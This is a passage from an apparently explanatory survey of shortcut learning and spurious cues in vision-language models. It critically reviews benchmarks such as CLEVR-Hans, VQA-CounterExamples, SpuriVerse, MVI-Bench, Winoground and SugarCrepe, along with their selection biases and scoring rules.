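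This test favours the method. No people took part, and a program supplied the complete class rule as feedback on the training images. The corrected system therefore had information that the uncorrected one lacked, including whether grey matters.

Stammer and colleagues also tried weaker, more realistic feedback, a single instruction never to use grey. Accuracy on class 1 rose from 53.0% to 83.5%, but overall accuracy rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%. The classes are equally large, so average accuracy on the other two must have fallen from about 96% to 83%, apparently because the cue was removed.

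Even writing the instruction about grey requires already knowing that grey is a false cue. Other methods have similar requirements. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes one that locates a cue in a network's internal vectors by training a simple classifier to separate images with the cue from images without it. Each image must be labelled as having the cue or not.

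### Whether explanations reveal a shortcut

Someone who doesn't know the cue might discover it from the model's explanations, if the explanations are accurate. Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues (2026) tested this in *GridVQA-X* for methods that explain how a model combines an image with a question. They trained two models with the MDETR architecture and made one of them learn a shortcut.

The images are grids of coloured shapes, and a typical question is "How many red squares are left of the blue circle?" In the shortcut model's training data, every red square is left of the blue circle, so the model can answer correctly by counting all the red squares and ignoring the circle. The other model's training data include red squares that are not left of the circle. If a question has several spatial conditions, the generator tries to add an object for each condition that violates only that condition,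 so that ignoring any of them gives a wrong answer.

The shortcut model scored 100% on its own kind of data and 49% on the other model's data. It scored 8% on questions that described objects by both colour and shape and involved two reference objects. It still correctly answered every question that had no spatial relation, so its problem was specific to relations.

The explanation methods mostly failed to give clearly different results for the two models, as an accurate method should. One measure was the share of a heat map's highlighting that fell on the objects needed to answer the question. MultiViz scored about 0.44 for both models. MultiSHAP scored 0.689 for the shortcut model and 0.616 for the other, so the model that ignored relations appeared to be the better reasoner. MultiSHAP was good at finding objects that matched the description, but it also highlighted matching objects in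 the wrong places.

EMAP estimates how much of a model's predictive power depends on combining the image with the question. For the shortcut model, the estimate was about 60%. This may be partly right, although Belsare and colleagues treat it as an error. The model has to read "red squares" in the question and find them in the image, which requires combining the two. EMAP doesn't measure whether the model also used the spatial relation.

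For the model trained without the shortcut, EMAP's estimate fell from 0.821 to 0.673 on one type of counting question as the number of reference objects rose from one to three. Belsare and colleagues expected it to rise, because the model has to combine more information when there are more reference objects. The experiments used only one architecture and very simple images, but methods that cannot detect a known shortcut in such images are unlikely to reliably detect unknown ones in photographs.

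### Systems that reason with explicit rules

In *Neuro-Symbolic Forward Reasoning*, Shindo, Dhami and Kersting (2021) avoided the false cues by giving their system the class rules as logic programs. Slot Attention lists the objects, and the system converts the list into facts with probabilities. If one object is a large cube with probability 0.9 and another is a large cylinder with probability 0.8, that pair satisfies the rule for class 1 with probability 0.72. The system combines the results for all possible pairs to decide whether the image belongs to the class.

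The system scored 98.2% on the CLEVR-Hans3 validation set and 98.4% on the test set. The rule it received does not mention grey, so it could not learn that cue. The result mainly shows that its perception was accurate. Shindo and colleagues say the system is robust to false cues if the rules are available. On the CLEVR-Hans7 test set it scored 92.2%, slightly below the corrected neuro-symbolic system's 95.0%, even though it had the right rules.

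Some later systems learn the rules without relying on the cues. *Abductive Logical Rule Induction by Bridging Inductive Logic Programming and Multimodal Large Language Models* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that one of these, NEUMANN, scored 96.7% in validation and 97.4% in the test. It used human-designed background knowledge and perception trained on CLEVR. Without that perception training, it scored 67.4% and 68.2%, so it made more errors, but they still did not depend on the cue.

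Tiwari, Schwalbe and Finzel (2026), in *Weakly supervised concept Bottleneck Learning for Robust Two stage Object centric visual reasoning*, reduced the need for labels by training the perception network with object labels for at most 15% of the images. They used a separate program to learn the rules. They report that the two-stage system's accuracy on both versions of CLEVR-Hans is competitive with that of systems that train perception and reasoning together. Rule learners like this one may do well partly because they favour short rules, and the intended rule for class 1 is shorter than the one that includes grey.

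Dividing an image into objects is not enough by itself. The system in *Transparent Visual Reasoning via Object-Centric Agent Collaboration* (2025) fell from 78.5% to 52.6% on CLEVR-Hans3. In *Object-Centric Case-Based Reasoning via Argumentation* (2025), Slot Attention with a simple classifier scored 53.0% in the test, and an ordinary network scored 48.7%. A model that followed both planted cues but made no other errors would score about 54% if metal and rubber spheres are equally common. These models may therefore have learned the metal cue as well, but ordinary mistakes could also explain the low scores.

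### Vision-language models on CLEVR-Hans

Peng and colleagues also tested a seven-billion-parameter vision-language model from the Qwen family. They showed it training images in groups of five, asked it to infer a rule from each group, and kept the most common rule for each class. The model then compared each test image with the three rules and chose a class. Working alone, it scored 54.8% in validation and 51.6% in the test, compared with 33% for guessing. When a logic program used the model's descriptions to find the rules, the scores were 88.4% and 81.9%.

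Both falls are much smaller than the ordinary network's 29 points, but this doesn't prove that the rules left out grey. The model had to choose one of three classes, so it could still pick class 1 as the closest match when the cube was red. Perception was a larger problem because the model's descriptions often omitted relevant properties and included irrelevant ones.

Wüst, Stammer and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs*, gave models ten images that followed a rule and ten that did not, then asked them to sort new images. Five open models scored 46–50%, no better than guessing. GPT-5 with extended reasoning scored 65.0% in a single run on 60 images. When a search program looked for a rule that fitted the open models' descriptions of the images, accuracy rose to 66–86%. The models did little better than chance when they proposed a rule themselves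 from the same descriptions, so much of the difficulty lay in finding the rule.

These scores don't measure resistance to the planted cues, because Wüst and colleagues used the original validation set as their test set, and the large cube in class 1 was grey there too. A model that required the cube to be grey would not have scored any lower. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do much better.

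The study did find a false cue that nobody had planted. One of the programs based on Qwen3-VL's descriptions used the colours "red" and "gold", which have nothing to do with the class rules. In one task, a rule about red objects and gold cylinders happened to fit 19 of the 20 example images. The researchers could spot the problem because the programs were readable. They removed both words from the vocabulary, and accuracy rose by 13.3 points.

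## Finding false cues in real data and in trained models

Stammer and colleagues planted grey as a false cue in CLEVR-Hans, so they knew it was there. False cues in a large collection of photographs are unplanned, so researchers first have to find them. They can search the training data for patterns that predict the answer. If the data are secret or too large to search, they can instead start from a trained model's errors and try to work out what caused them.

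### Mining rules from a training set

Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, searched the training set of VQA v2. They reduced each of its roughly 413,000 examples to the words in the question, the objects that a detector found in the image, and the answer. An algorithm then looked for combinations that occur often and turned them into rules. One rule is

"what" + "sport" + racket in the image → "tennis"

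A rule's support is the number of examples that contain its words and objects. Its confidence is the share of those examples where its answer is correct.

| | Training set | Validation set |
|---|---|---|
| Examples that match the rule (support) | 667 | 291 |
| Matching examples with the answer "tennis" | 654 | 288 |
| Confidence | 98.05% | 98.97% |

The rule is almost a definition of tennis, but it ignores word order and the positions of objects. It fails on the question "What sport field is in the background?" when the image shows a racket in front of a soccer field.

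Dancette and colleagues kept rules with a support of about eight or more and a confidence of at least 30%. When two rules had the same conditions but different answers, they kept the one with the higher confidence. They also dropped a rule if a shorter version of it was more reliable. This left about 1.12 million rules. Roughly 90% of them combine words with objects, so a question-only baseline cannot detect them.

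The resulting test, VQA-CounterExamples, consists of the 63,298 validation questions for which every matching rule gives a wrong answer. Another 147,681 questions, which the researchers call easy, have at least one matching rule that gives the right answer. An exception to the tennis rule therefore enters the test only if every other matching rule is also wrong. If another rule linked "sport" and "field" to "soccer", for example, the question about the background would count as easy.

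### How models did on the counterexamples

Unlike VQA-CP, this test needs no special training set, so researchers can use it on any model trained on VQA v2. The table gives accuracy in percent, with VQA-CP v2 for comparison. The first row is a classifier that combines the mined rules' predictions by voting, and BLOCK is an attention network that combines image and question in a more complex way than BUTD does.

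| Model | All validation questions | Easy questions | Counterexamples | VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mined rules | 42.3 | 61.1 | 0.0 | 22.6 |
| Question-only network | 44.1 | 58.6 | 11.6 | 16.0 |
| BUTD | 63.5 | 76.7 | 33.9 | 39.7 |
| BLOCK | 63.9 | 77.7 | 32.9 | 38.7 |
| ViLBERT, pretrained | 67.8 | 80.5 | 39.2 | not tested |
| BUTD with RUBi | 61.9 | 75.0 | 32.3 | 44.2 |
| BUTD with Learned-Mixin and penalty | 61.2 | 73.1 | 34.3 | 52.1 |
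| BUTD with random images | 63.3 | 76.2 | 34.4 | 55.4 |

The debiasing methods, which had raised accuracy on VQA-CP by up to 16 points, made almost no difference here. The best one raised accuracy on the counterexamples by half a point, and RUBi lowered it by more than a point. This is further evidence that their success depended on how VQA-CP changes the answer frequencies.

BUTD's accuracy was 43 points lower on the counterexamples than on the easy questions, but shortcuts probably don't explain the whole gap. Most yes/no questions are in the easy set, so the counterexamples more often require a model to choose from many possible answers. Some counterexamples come from errors by the object detector, which in one image labelled a scooter as a skateboard. When Dancette and colleagues replaced the detector's labels with human ones, BUTD's accuracy on the counterexamples rose to 37.8%, but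 the debiasing methods still barely helped.

They also looked for rules that always gave the same answer as a model. One rule predicts "skateboarding" if the question contains "sport", "this" and "what" and the image contains a skateboard. It matches 31 validation questions and is right for 27. BUTD and ViLBERT answered "skateboarding" to all 31, including the four where it was wrong, while the question-only network mostly answered "baseball". This pattern is stronger evidence of a shortcut than a low average score. However, the researchers chose this rule for its high agreement with the models, so it doesn't show how common such shortcuts are.

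PaliGemma, a later model, scored 71.7% on the counterexamples in results reported in 2025, nearly twice ViLBERT's score. That is about 15 points below PaliGemma's accuracy on the whole validation set, compared with a gap of 29 points for ViLBERT.

### SpuriVerse: from an error to a cue

Mining rules requires access to the training data, which the developers of most large vision-language models do not publish. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) therefore started with the errors of one such model, GPT-4o, on four existing multiple-choice benchmarks. The table shows how many questions remained after each step.

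| Step | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Collect questions from the four benchmarks | 55,911 |
| Keep those that GPT-4o answers wrongly | 11,225 |
| Ask GPT-4o whether a false cue caused the error, and which one | 1,717 |
| Have people check the explanation and correct the cue if necessary | 194 |
| Test the cue on generated images | 124 |

The last step tests each suspected cue by comparing images with and without it. Suppose a photograph shows someone holding an umbrella in sunshine, and a model says that the weather is rainy. GPT-4o writes two descriptions of a sunny scene, one with an umbrella and one without. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, then makes ten images from each description, and people check that the images match. Yang and colleagues kept a cue if removing it raised accuracy by at least 30 percentage points for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max.

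The benchmark, SpuriVerse, contains the original image for each of the 124 cues and the ten generated images that include the cue, for 1,364 questions in total. In about a third of cases, the cue is an object that often appears alongside something else, such as ski poles carried by someone who is walking. In slightly more cases, the most prominent thing in the picture misleads the model, such as a figure jumping in the centre when the question is about someone sitting in the corner.

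The generated images are a valuable check because GPT-4o's explanation of its own error might be wrong, and the prompt for that step described the error as most likely due to a spurious correlation. But ten images per description is a small sample. Suppose that a cue had no effect, that each of the three models was right on half of the images, and that all the answers were independent. At least one model would still show a 30-point difference about a third of the time, so some of the 124 cues may have no real effect.

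### Scores below chance

The table shows some of the 15 models' scores, in percent, from the published version of *Escaping the SpuriVerse*. The ordinary questions are a random sample from the same four benchmarks.

| Model | Original images with a cue | Generated images with a cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 35.0 | 41.6 | 77.9 |
| o4-mini | 33.9 | 50.5 | 83.7 |
| o3 | 31.9 | 50.3 | 85.1 |
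| Qwen-VL-Max | 27.1 | 43.3 | 78.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 18.9 | 24.0 | 75.6 |
| GPT-4o | 17.3 | 47.2 | 82.2 |
| Random guessing | 40.7 | 40.7 | 40.7 |

The 35.0% that the abstract gives as the best score of a closed model belongs to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model. The best closed model was o4-mini. The equivalent figure in the preprint was 37.1%, for Qwen-VL-Max, although two open models had scored 37.9%. The published table gives averages with margins of error, while the preprint gave single figures. Averaging alone can't explain Qwen-VL-Max's ten-point drop between the two versions, because its margin is only about one point. The model behind the company's interface or some detail of the test may have changed.

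With only 124 original images, each answer is worth 0.8 points. The scores also seem sensitive to the setup. Llama-3.2-11B scores 25.3% in the published paper's main comparison and 35.5% in its comparison of prompts.

Yang and colleagues attribute the low scores to the cues, but the ordinary questions they use for comparison also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cues' effect. The generated images without the cue would be a better comparison. The researchers used these images to choose the 124 cues but left the images out of the main results.

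Explicit warnings about false cues helped. On the original images, GPT-4o scored 16.1% when asked directly, 25.0% when told to think step by step, and 41.9%, barely above chance, when told to describe possible false cues and then answer without using them. This warning lowered its accuracy on ordinary questions by only two points.

### A test made from one model's errors

GPT-4o scores lowest of all 15 models on the original images but third-highest on both the generated images and the ordinary questions. This is probably because Yang and colleagues chose the original images because GPT-4o had got them wrong. Its answers at that stage would score 0%, and it reached 17.3% only because it answered some of the questions differently when the researchers asked again.

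The effect extends to other models that make similar errors. Suppose models A and B each get 200 of 1,000 questions wrong, including 120 that both get wrong. The table shows how they would score on tests made from each other's errors.

| Test | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 questions | 80% | 80% |
| The 200 questions that A got wrong | 0% | 40% |
| The 200 questions that B got wrong | 40% | 0% |

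The two models are equally good, yet each test shows a 40-point difference between them. Both also seem far weaker than they are. A score below chance on SpuriVerse's original images is therefore partly a result of the selection and doesn't mean that false cues mislead these models most of the time.

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) studied this kind of selection in language tests. Each of 18 models was used in turn to filter out easy questions, and all the models were then tested on what remained. On one dataset, most models had scored 80–90% on the full set, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. The ranking of the models varied with the filter model, and models did especially badly on the questions left by a filter model with the same pretrained base. Filtering also tended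 to keep questions on which human annotators disagreed, so the comparisons depended heavily on disputed answers.

Using several models to select the questions reduces the problem but does not remove it. Li (2026) proves in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* that taking part in the selection can never help a model if the test scores the same answers it gave during selection. For example, suppose a benchmark keeps a question when fewer than two of four models answer it correctly. If exactly one of the first three models is right, the benchmark drops the question if the fourth is also right and keeps it if the fourth is wrong.

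Li measured the effect on BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark. The penalty also applied when the models answered in a different prompt format. When half of the models used for selection came from one family, other members of that family were at a small disadvantage even though they weren't used themselves.

SpuriVerse's generated images are fairer to GPT-4o because they are new, but selection also affects them. Yang and colleagues kept a cue if at least one of three models did much worse on the images with the cue, then scored those models on the same images. Scoring the models on a fresh set of generated images would avoid this.

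### Did fine-tuning teach models to avoid shortcuts?

Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned two models on 70% of the cues, using 10% for validation and 20% for testing, and averaged the results over five splits. The table shows percent accuracy on original images with unseen cues and on ordinary questions.

| Fine-tuned on | Llama-3.2-11B, unseen cues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, unseen cues | Llama-3.2-11B, ordinary | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ordinary |
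|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.6 | 35.2 | 73.4 | 81.2 |
| Ordinary questions | 48.8 | 34.4 | 71.2 | 79.8 |
| Original images with cues | 59.2 | 45.6 | 66.5 | 81.4 |
| Generated images with cues | 80.0 | 78.4 | 56.8 | 67.2 |
| Generated images and ordinary questions | 71.2 | 64.8 | 64.7 | 74.5 |

Training on generated images more than doubled Qwen's accuracy on cues it had never seen. Yang and colleagues conclude that models can learn a general skill of ignoring a dominant cue and attending to the whole scene. They interpret the lower accuracy on ordinary questions as a sign that models normally rely on shortcuts to do well.

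However, SpuriVerse contains a shortcut of its own. Ye, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Unbiased Visual Reasoning with Controlled Visual Inputs* that option B is correct for more than 60% of the questions. A model can therefore score over 60% by always choosing B, without looking at the image. If fine-tuning made Qwen choose correctly whenever the answer is B and left its accuracy at 35.2% on the other questions, it would score about 74%. This is an extreme case, since a model that favours B would probably do worse when B is wrong. But a preference for B could account for much of the rise to 78.4%, and could also explain why accuracy fell on ordinary questions.

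Ye and colleagues' experiments show how much the order of the answer options can matter. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-11B on 641 questions from other datasets, then tested it on SpuriVerse with the options in their original order and shuffled.

| Model | Original order | Shuffled options |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B | 39.6 | 39.8 |
| Llama-3.2-11B, fine-tuned | 50.2 | 40.2 |

With the answer options in their original order, fine-tuning seemed to improve accuracy by more than ten points, but almost all of the gain disappeared when the options were shuffled. This does not directly test Yang and colleagues' result, because the training questions were different. The next step would be to repeat their fine-tuning with shuffled options.

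Shuffling the options might not be enough, because a model could still do well by learning to say "no". If every question has either two or four options, a chance score of 40.7% implies that about 63% of them have two. Many of these may be yes/no questions in which a cue suggests "yes" but the right answer is "no". In one example, scaffolding and work clothes lead a model to say that some men are assembling parts of a building when they are not.

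Fine-tuning might also teach a model to reject whichever answer the most prominent cue suggests. That would work on SpuriVerse, where the cue is always misleading, but fail on ordinary questions, where the cue usually helps. VQA-CP had a similar weakness. A fairer test would mix misleading and helpful cues. Adding ordinary questions to the training data partly does this, and the gains on unseen cues were then smaller but still about 30 points.

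Ye and colleagues instead limited the image information available to the reasoning part of a system. In their system, VISTA, a language model without access to the image sends simple questions to a vision-language model, such as how many cups are on the table. The vision-language model refuses questions that require interpretation. With shuffled options, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 37.5% alone, 47.4% with step-by-step reasoning, and 53.8% as part of VISTA after the language model had been trained on the 641 questions. Allowing the vision-language model to answer every question reduced the VISTA score to 51.4%, so the refusals account for only a small part of the improvement.

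Human reviewers also read the written reasoning for 30 questions. About 77% of VISTA's explanations did not rely on the false cue, compared with 43% for ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Reading the explanations gives more direct evidence than a score, but the sample is small and written reasoning may not fully reflect how a model reached its answer.

### MVI-Bench: normal and misleading pairs

*MVI-Bench* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses 624 pairs of images to test how much misleading visual details affect a model. Both images in a pair have the same four-option question. One image is normal, and the other contains something easily mistaken, such as stools that look like mushrooms. The six categories of misleading detail are visual resemblance, pictures mistaken for real objects, confusing materials, mirror reflections, partly hidden objects and visual illusions. The researchers shuffled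 the answer options for every query.

They measure sensitivity as

|accuracy on normal images − accuracy on misleading images| / accuracy on normal images

On visual illusions, GPT-5 Chat scored 90% with normal images and 61% with misleading ones, so its sensitivity was 29/90, or 32%. The table gives overall results, in percent, for people and some of the 18 models.

| Model | Accuracy on misleading images | Sensitivity |
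|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Chat | 63.8 | 23.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62.8 | 20.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.5 | 22.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 58.2 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 41.5 | 45.0 |
| InternVL3-2B | 39.6 | 47.7 |
| People | 98.2 | 1.6 |

A model with lower sensitivity can still be less accurate. When objects were partly hidden, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a sensitivity of 9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro had 16%, but Pro was more accurate on both the normal and the misleading images.

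MVI-Bench also used models to select its questions. Chen and colleagues tested InternVL3-2B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 789 image pairs and removed 165 of the pairs that both models got right on both images. Without this step, the two models would have scored about 52% and 54% on misleading images instead of 40% and 42%, assuming their answers stayed the same. SAIL-VL2-2B, a model of similar size that was not used in the selection, scored 48% on the final benchmark. It may be a better model, but the selection makes the comparison unfair.

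The pairs are not perfectly matched either. People or editing software had altered 76% of the normal images, often by removing the misleading detail, while most of the misleading images were unedited photographs. The editing could therefore explain some of the difference in accuracy. A model that mistakes a reflection for a real object may also have poor perception, without relying on any pattern from its training data.

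Better perception did help. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B also received a detailed caption written by GPT-4.1, its accuracy on misleading images rose from 46.0% to 53.9%, but captions it wrote itself made no difference. Extended reasoning raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 52.1% to 63.1% and GPT-5's by less than a point, but slightly lowered SAIL-VL2-8B's.

In about 4% of cases, a model was right about the misleading image and wrong about the normal one. When asked how many books were in one misleading image, Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly answered "2", but it had counted two overlapping books as one and a receipt as the other. The answer changed when Chen and colleagues covered the receipt. The benchmark would have counted the original answer as a success.

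### Searching for cues automatically

The models tested on SpuriVerse and MVI-Bench date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do much better. Researchers have since worked on finding cues with less human effort. In *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), a language model suggests things that often appear with an object, and a detector checks which images contain them. For boats and water, this would give four groups of images:

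| | Water | No water |
|---|---|---|
| Boat | both the object and the cue | the object without its usual cue |
| No boat | the cue alone | neither |

A model that relies on water to detect boats will tend to report boats in images of water without boats and miss boats on dry land. The method then trains the model not to report an object when only the cue is present, while preserving its correct answers when the object appears without the cue. It still depends on the language model suggesting the right cues. *SPELUNKA* (2026) aims to find associations that nobody anticipated and label them meaningfully, without needing a classification task chosen in advance.

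## Pairs of images and captions that differ in one property

Researchers test dual encoders such as CLIP by checking whether they match images with the right captions. If two captions mention the same things and differ only in how those things are combined, a model cannot choose between them just by recognising which things are in the picture.

### Winoground's two-by-two test

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) contains 400 examples, each with two images and two captions. The captions contain the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". Four experts wrote the captions and searched a commercial photo library for matching pictures. VQA v2 had already paired one question with two images, but Winoground also varies the text.

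Call the captions C₀ and C₁ and their matching images I₀ and I₁. The model gives each of the four combinations a similarity score, s(C, I). An example passes the image-to-text test if each image scores higher with its own caption than with the other one:

s(C₀, I₀) > s(C₁, I₀) and s(C₁, I₁) > s(C₀, I₁)

It passes the text-to-image test if each caption scores higher with its own image:

s(C₀, I₀) > s(C₀, I₁) and s(C₁, I₁) > s(C₁, I₀)

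A model passes the group test if it passes both of the other tests. Thrush and colleagues call the first result the text score and the second the image score, but *Why is Winoground Hard?* (2022) swaps the names.

If the four scores are random and independent, the chance of passing each of the first two tests is 1/2 × 1/2 = 25%, because each test makes two comparisons that have no score in common. The group test requires both matching scores to be higher than both mismatched ones. This happens in 4 of the 24 possible orders of the scores, so the chance of passing is 4/24, or 16.7%. This is higher than 25% × 25% because the first two tests use the same four scores.

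The table shows results in percent. VinVL and UNITER are transformers that receive detected objects along with the caption.

| | Image-to-text | Text-to-image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.5 | 88.5 | 85.5 |
| VinVL | 37.8 | 17.8 | 14.5 |
| UNITER, large version | 38.0 | 14.0 | 10.5 |
| CLIP | 30.8 | 10.5 | 8.0 |
| VisualBERT | 15.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Random scores | 25.0 | 25.0 | 16.7 |

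No model reached chance on the group test, and all did worse at choosing images than at choosing captions. Newer dual encoders have the same problems. *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025) reports that SigLIP 2 scored 37.3% on image-to-text, 13.3% on text-to-image and 10.8% on the group test.

### How a model can do worse than chance

These invented scores show how a model can fail even though it has noticed the difference between the captions:

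| | I₀: plants around a bulb | I₁: bulb around plants |
|---|---|---|
| C₀: "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| C₁: "a lightbulb surrounding some plants" | 0.24 | 0.31 |

Each image scores higher with its own caption, so the example passes the image-to-text test. But both captions score higher with I₁, perhaps because its bulb is easier to see, so the example fails the text-to-image test and therefore the group test.

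Any four scores contain three separate differences. Let a be the average difference between the two captions, b the average difference between the two images, and m the advantage of the correct pairing:

m = [s(C₀, I₀) + s(C₁, I₁) − s(C₀, I₁) − s(C₁, I₀)] / 2

An example passes image-to-text if m > |a|, text-to-image if m > |b|, and the group test if m is larger than both |a| and |b|. In the example, m is 0.02, a is 0 and b is −0.05. The model's scores contain some information about which caption goes with which image, but its general tendency to score I₁ higher outweighs it.

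For each image, a model that ignores word order gives both captions almost the same score, so m is close to zero. The model then matches both captions to the same image in nearly every example, and its group score is close to 0%, below the 16.7% expected by chance. A score below chance therefore doesn't show that a model tends to match captions with the wrong images.

In some Winoground pairs, both images come from the same series of photographs and show the same people against a similar background. Most models had a group score of 0% on these pairs, compared with 91% for people. Thrush and colleagues suggest that the image encoders may be too weak to tell such similar pictures apart. The percentages are all multiples of 1/23, so this result seems to come from only 23 examples.

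Winoground also tests abilities other than composition. One pair depends on whether "the kid looks at them with the magnifying glass" describes a child looking through the glass or just holding it. All ten crowd workers accepted one of the captions for both images. People scored only 41% on the examples that require this kind of interpretation.

### Comparing sums instead of single scores

Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Test-Time Matching*, argue that the group score underestimates models. Their alternative, GroupMatch, adds up the scores for each way of pairing the images with the captions and chooses the higher total. An example passes if

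s(C₀, I₀) + s(C₁, I₁) > s(C₀, I₁) + s(C₁, I₀)

This is the same as m > 0, so general preferences for a caption or an image cancel out. The lightbulb example passes, with 0.57 against 0.53.

On Winoground, this rule raised the score of SigLIP-B16, a small dual encoder, from 10.3% to 67.0%. GPT-4.1's score rose from 69.8% to 91.4%, above the human score of 85.5%. For GPT-4.1, Zhu and colleagues measured similarity as the probability that the model would answer "yes" when asked whether an image showed what the caption described.

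Much of SigLIP's rise comes from the easier rule. There are two ways to pair the images with the captions, so guessing scores 50% instead of 16.7%. SigLIP's 67% is about a third of the way from chance to a perfect score. This is still good evidence that the model has some of the relevant information, which its score of 10.3% did not show. GPT-4.1's gain is more impressive, from 64% to 83% of the way from chance to a perfect score.

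The comparison with people is unfair because their 85.5% comes from the stricter rule, and scoring them with GroupMatch could only raise it. They also saw one image and one caption at a time and didn't know that the examples came in pairs.

Zhu and colleagues point out that a model can turn a correct pairing into a correct group score by training on that pairing at test time. The training relies on knowing that each image in a group of two has exactly one matching caption, though it uses no answer key. When they removed the groups and matched all of Winoground's images and captions at once, SigLIP-B16 assigned 44.4% of images correctly. A model that used the words to find the right two captions for every image, then guessed between them, would score about 50%.

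The full method, Test-Time Matching, repeats the training, starting with the pairings where one total is much higher than the other (usually 15–30% of the groups) and gradually adding less certain ones. With this method, SigLIP-B16 reached 72.5% on Winoground. The method also improved results on tests with one image and several captions, where GroupMatch and the ordinary rule are identical, so its gains don't come only from changing the rule.

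The group score is better for testing image search. It penalizes a strong preference for some images, which is a real fault when a search engine has to rank pictures for one caption at a time. GroupMatch is better for finding out whether a model has any information about how the parts combine.

### Captions that give the answer away

Finding image pairs by hand is slow, so several larger benchmarks altered only the caption. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) introduced ARO, which has more than 50,000 test cases. For instance, a model has to choose between "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse" as the caption for a photograph. Other cases swap properties between objects or shuffle the words of a caption.

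CLIP scored 62% on the swapped properties, where guessing would score 50%. BLIP, which can process an image and a caption together, scored 88% on them but was close to chance on relations expressed by verbs.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues also explain why ordinary training might not teach word order. They shuffled the words of every caption in two standard image-search tests, and most models lost little accuracy. Few other pictures in a typical collection contain both a horse and grass, so a model can find the right one without using word order. CLIP's training is a similar search task and rarely penalises this shortcut. To discourage it, they trained NegCLIP, a version of CLIP, with shuffled captions and similar images as extra wrong answers.

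But ARO's wrong captions are often absurd. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested two models that receive only the captions, one that rates plausibility and one that rates grammar. Choosing the caption with the higher rating beat the best of 17 CLIP models on nine of ten tasks from ARO, VL-CheckList and CREPE. The computer-generated captions in these benchmarks include "Olives and grape inside a plate".

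Hsieh and colleagues built a replacement, SugarCrepe, in three steps:

1. ChatGPT rewrites a correct caption by replacing, swapping or adding something, with instructions to keep it sensible and grammatical.
2. People remove rewritten captions that still fit the image. Changing "child" to "girl", for example, may not make a caption wrong.
3. A program removes examples until the two text-only models rate the wrong caption higher as often as the right one, by similar margins.

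The text-only models then scored 49–50% on the remaining 7,512 examples, where guessing would score 50%. The last step has the same limitation as a question-only baseline, because it detects only the cues that these two models can use.

SugarCrepe showed that some apparent progress had come from the flawed captions. The table compares CLIP after ordinary fine-tuning with CLIP after fine-tuning on wrong captions like those in the older tests. All figures are percentages.

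| Test | Ordinary fine-tuning | With similar wrong captions | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced words, older method | 77.1 | 94.5 | 95.3 |
| Replaced words, SugarCrepe | 84.8 | 88.3 | 98.7 |
| Swapped words, older method | 68.8 | 94.5 | 100.0 |
| Swapped words, SugarCrepe | 70.8 | 76.2 | 99.5 |

The extra training raised accuracy on swapped words by 26 points with the older method but by only five on SugarCrepe. The model had apparently learned to recognise badly made captions.

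### CompoSET: one edit to the same scene

SugarCrepe changes only the caption, so it doesn't test whether a model can choose between two images. Winoground does, but its paired photographs usually show different places and people. *CompoSET* (Delisle and Perona, 2026) introduces pairs in which both the image and the caption differ in a single property. One pair shows the same garden display with a red metal tin in one image and a blue tin in the other.

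Claude Sonnet 4.6 described 80 realistic scenes and suggested edits to them. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image drew each scene, then redrew it with instructions to change only the named detail. One of the researchers checked all 2,287 attempts and rejected 22.4%, leaving 1,776 pairs. A further check of 300 pairs found only two with an unintended change.

On average, 8% of the pixels differ noticeably within a pair, compared with about 97% for Winoground and four other benchmarks. Each scene has about 22 edited versions, so researchers can check whether a model struggles with the whole scene or only with particular edits. Nearly 95% of the variation in success was between edits of the same scene, which a benchmark with one edit per scene could not have measured.

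Delisle and Perona tested 22 dual encoders, and none reached the chance level of 16.7%. The table gives group scores in percent for four of them, with other benchmarks for comparison. DreamLIP is a dual encoder trained on detailed captions.

| | CompoSET | What's Up | Winoground | MMVP | ColorSwap | BiVLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels that differ | 8 | 11 | about 97 | about 97 | about 97 | about 97 |
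| CLIP B/32 | 4.4 | 2.2 | 7.5 | 8.1 | 8.7 | 47.2 |
| NegCLIP B/32 | 7.0 | 4.1 | 8.0 | 12.6 | 14.0 | 55.3 |
| DreamLIP B/16 | 13.7 | 5.4 | 11.5 | 16.3 | 61.0 | 53.9 |
| SigLIP 2 SO400M/14 | 13.9 | 4.2 | 15.2 | 31.1 | 39.7 | 49.5 |

The averages hide large differences between types of edit:

| Edit | CLIP B/32 | DreamLIP B/16 | SigLIP 2 SO400M/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| change one object's colour | 20.4 | 52.4 | 36.2 |
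| swap the colours of two objects | 2.2 | 18.6 | 3.5 |
| change one object's material | 1.7 | 12.2 | 13.7 |
| swap the materials of two objects | 0.0 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| change what someone is doing | 7.9 | 17.5 | 48.8 |
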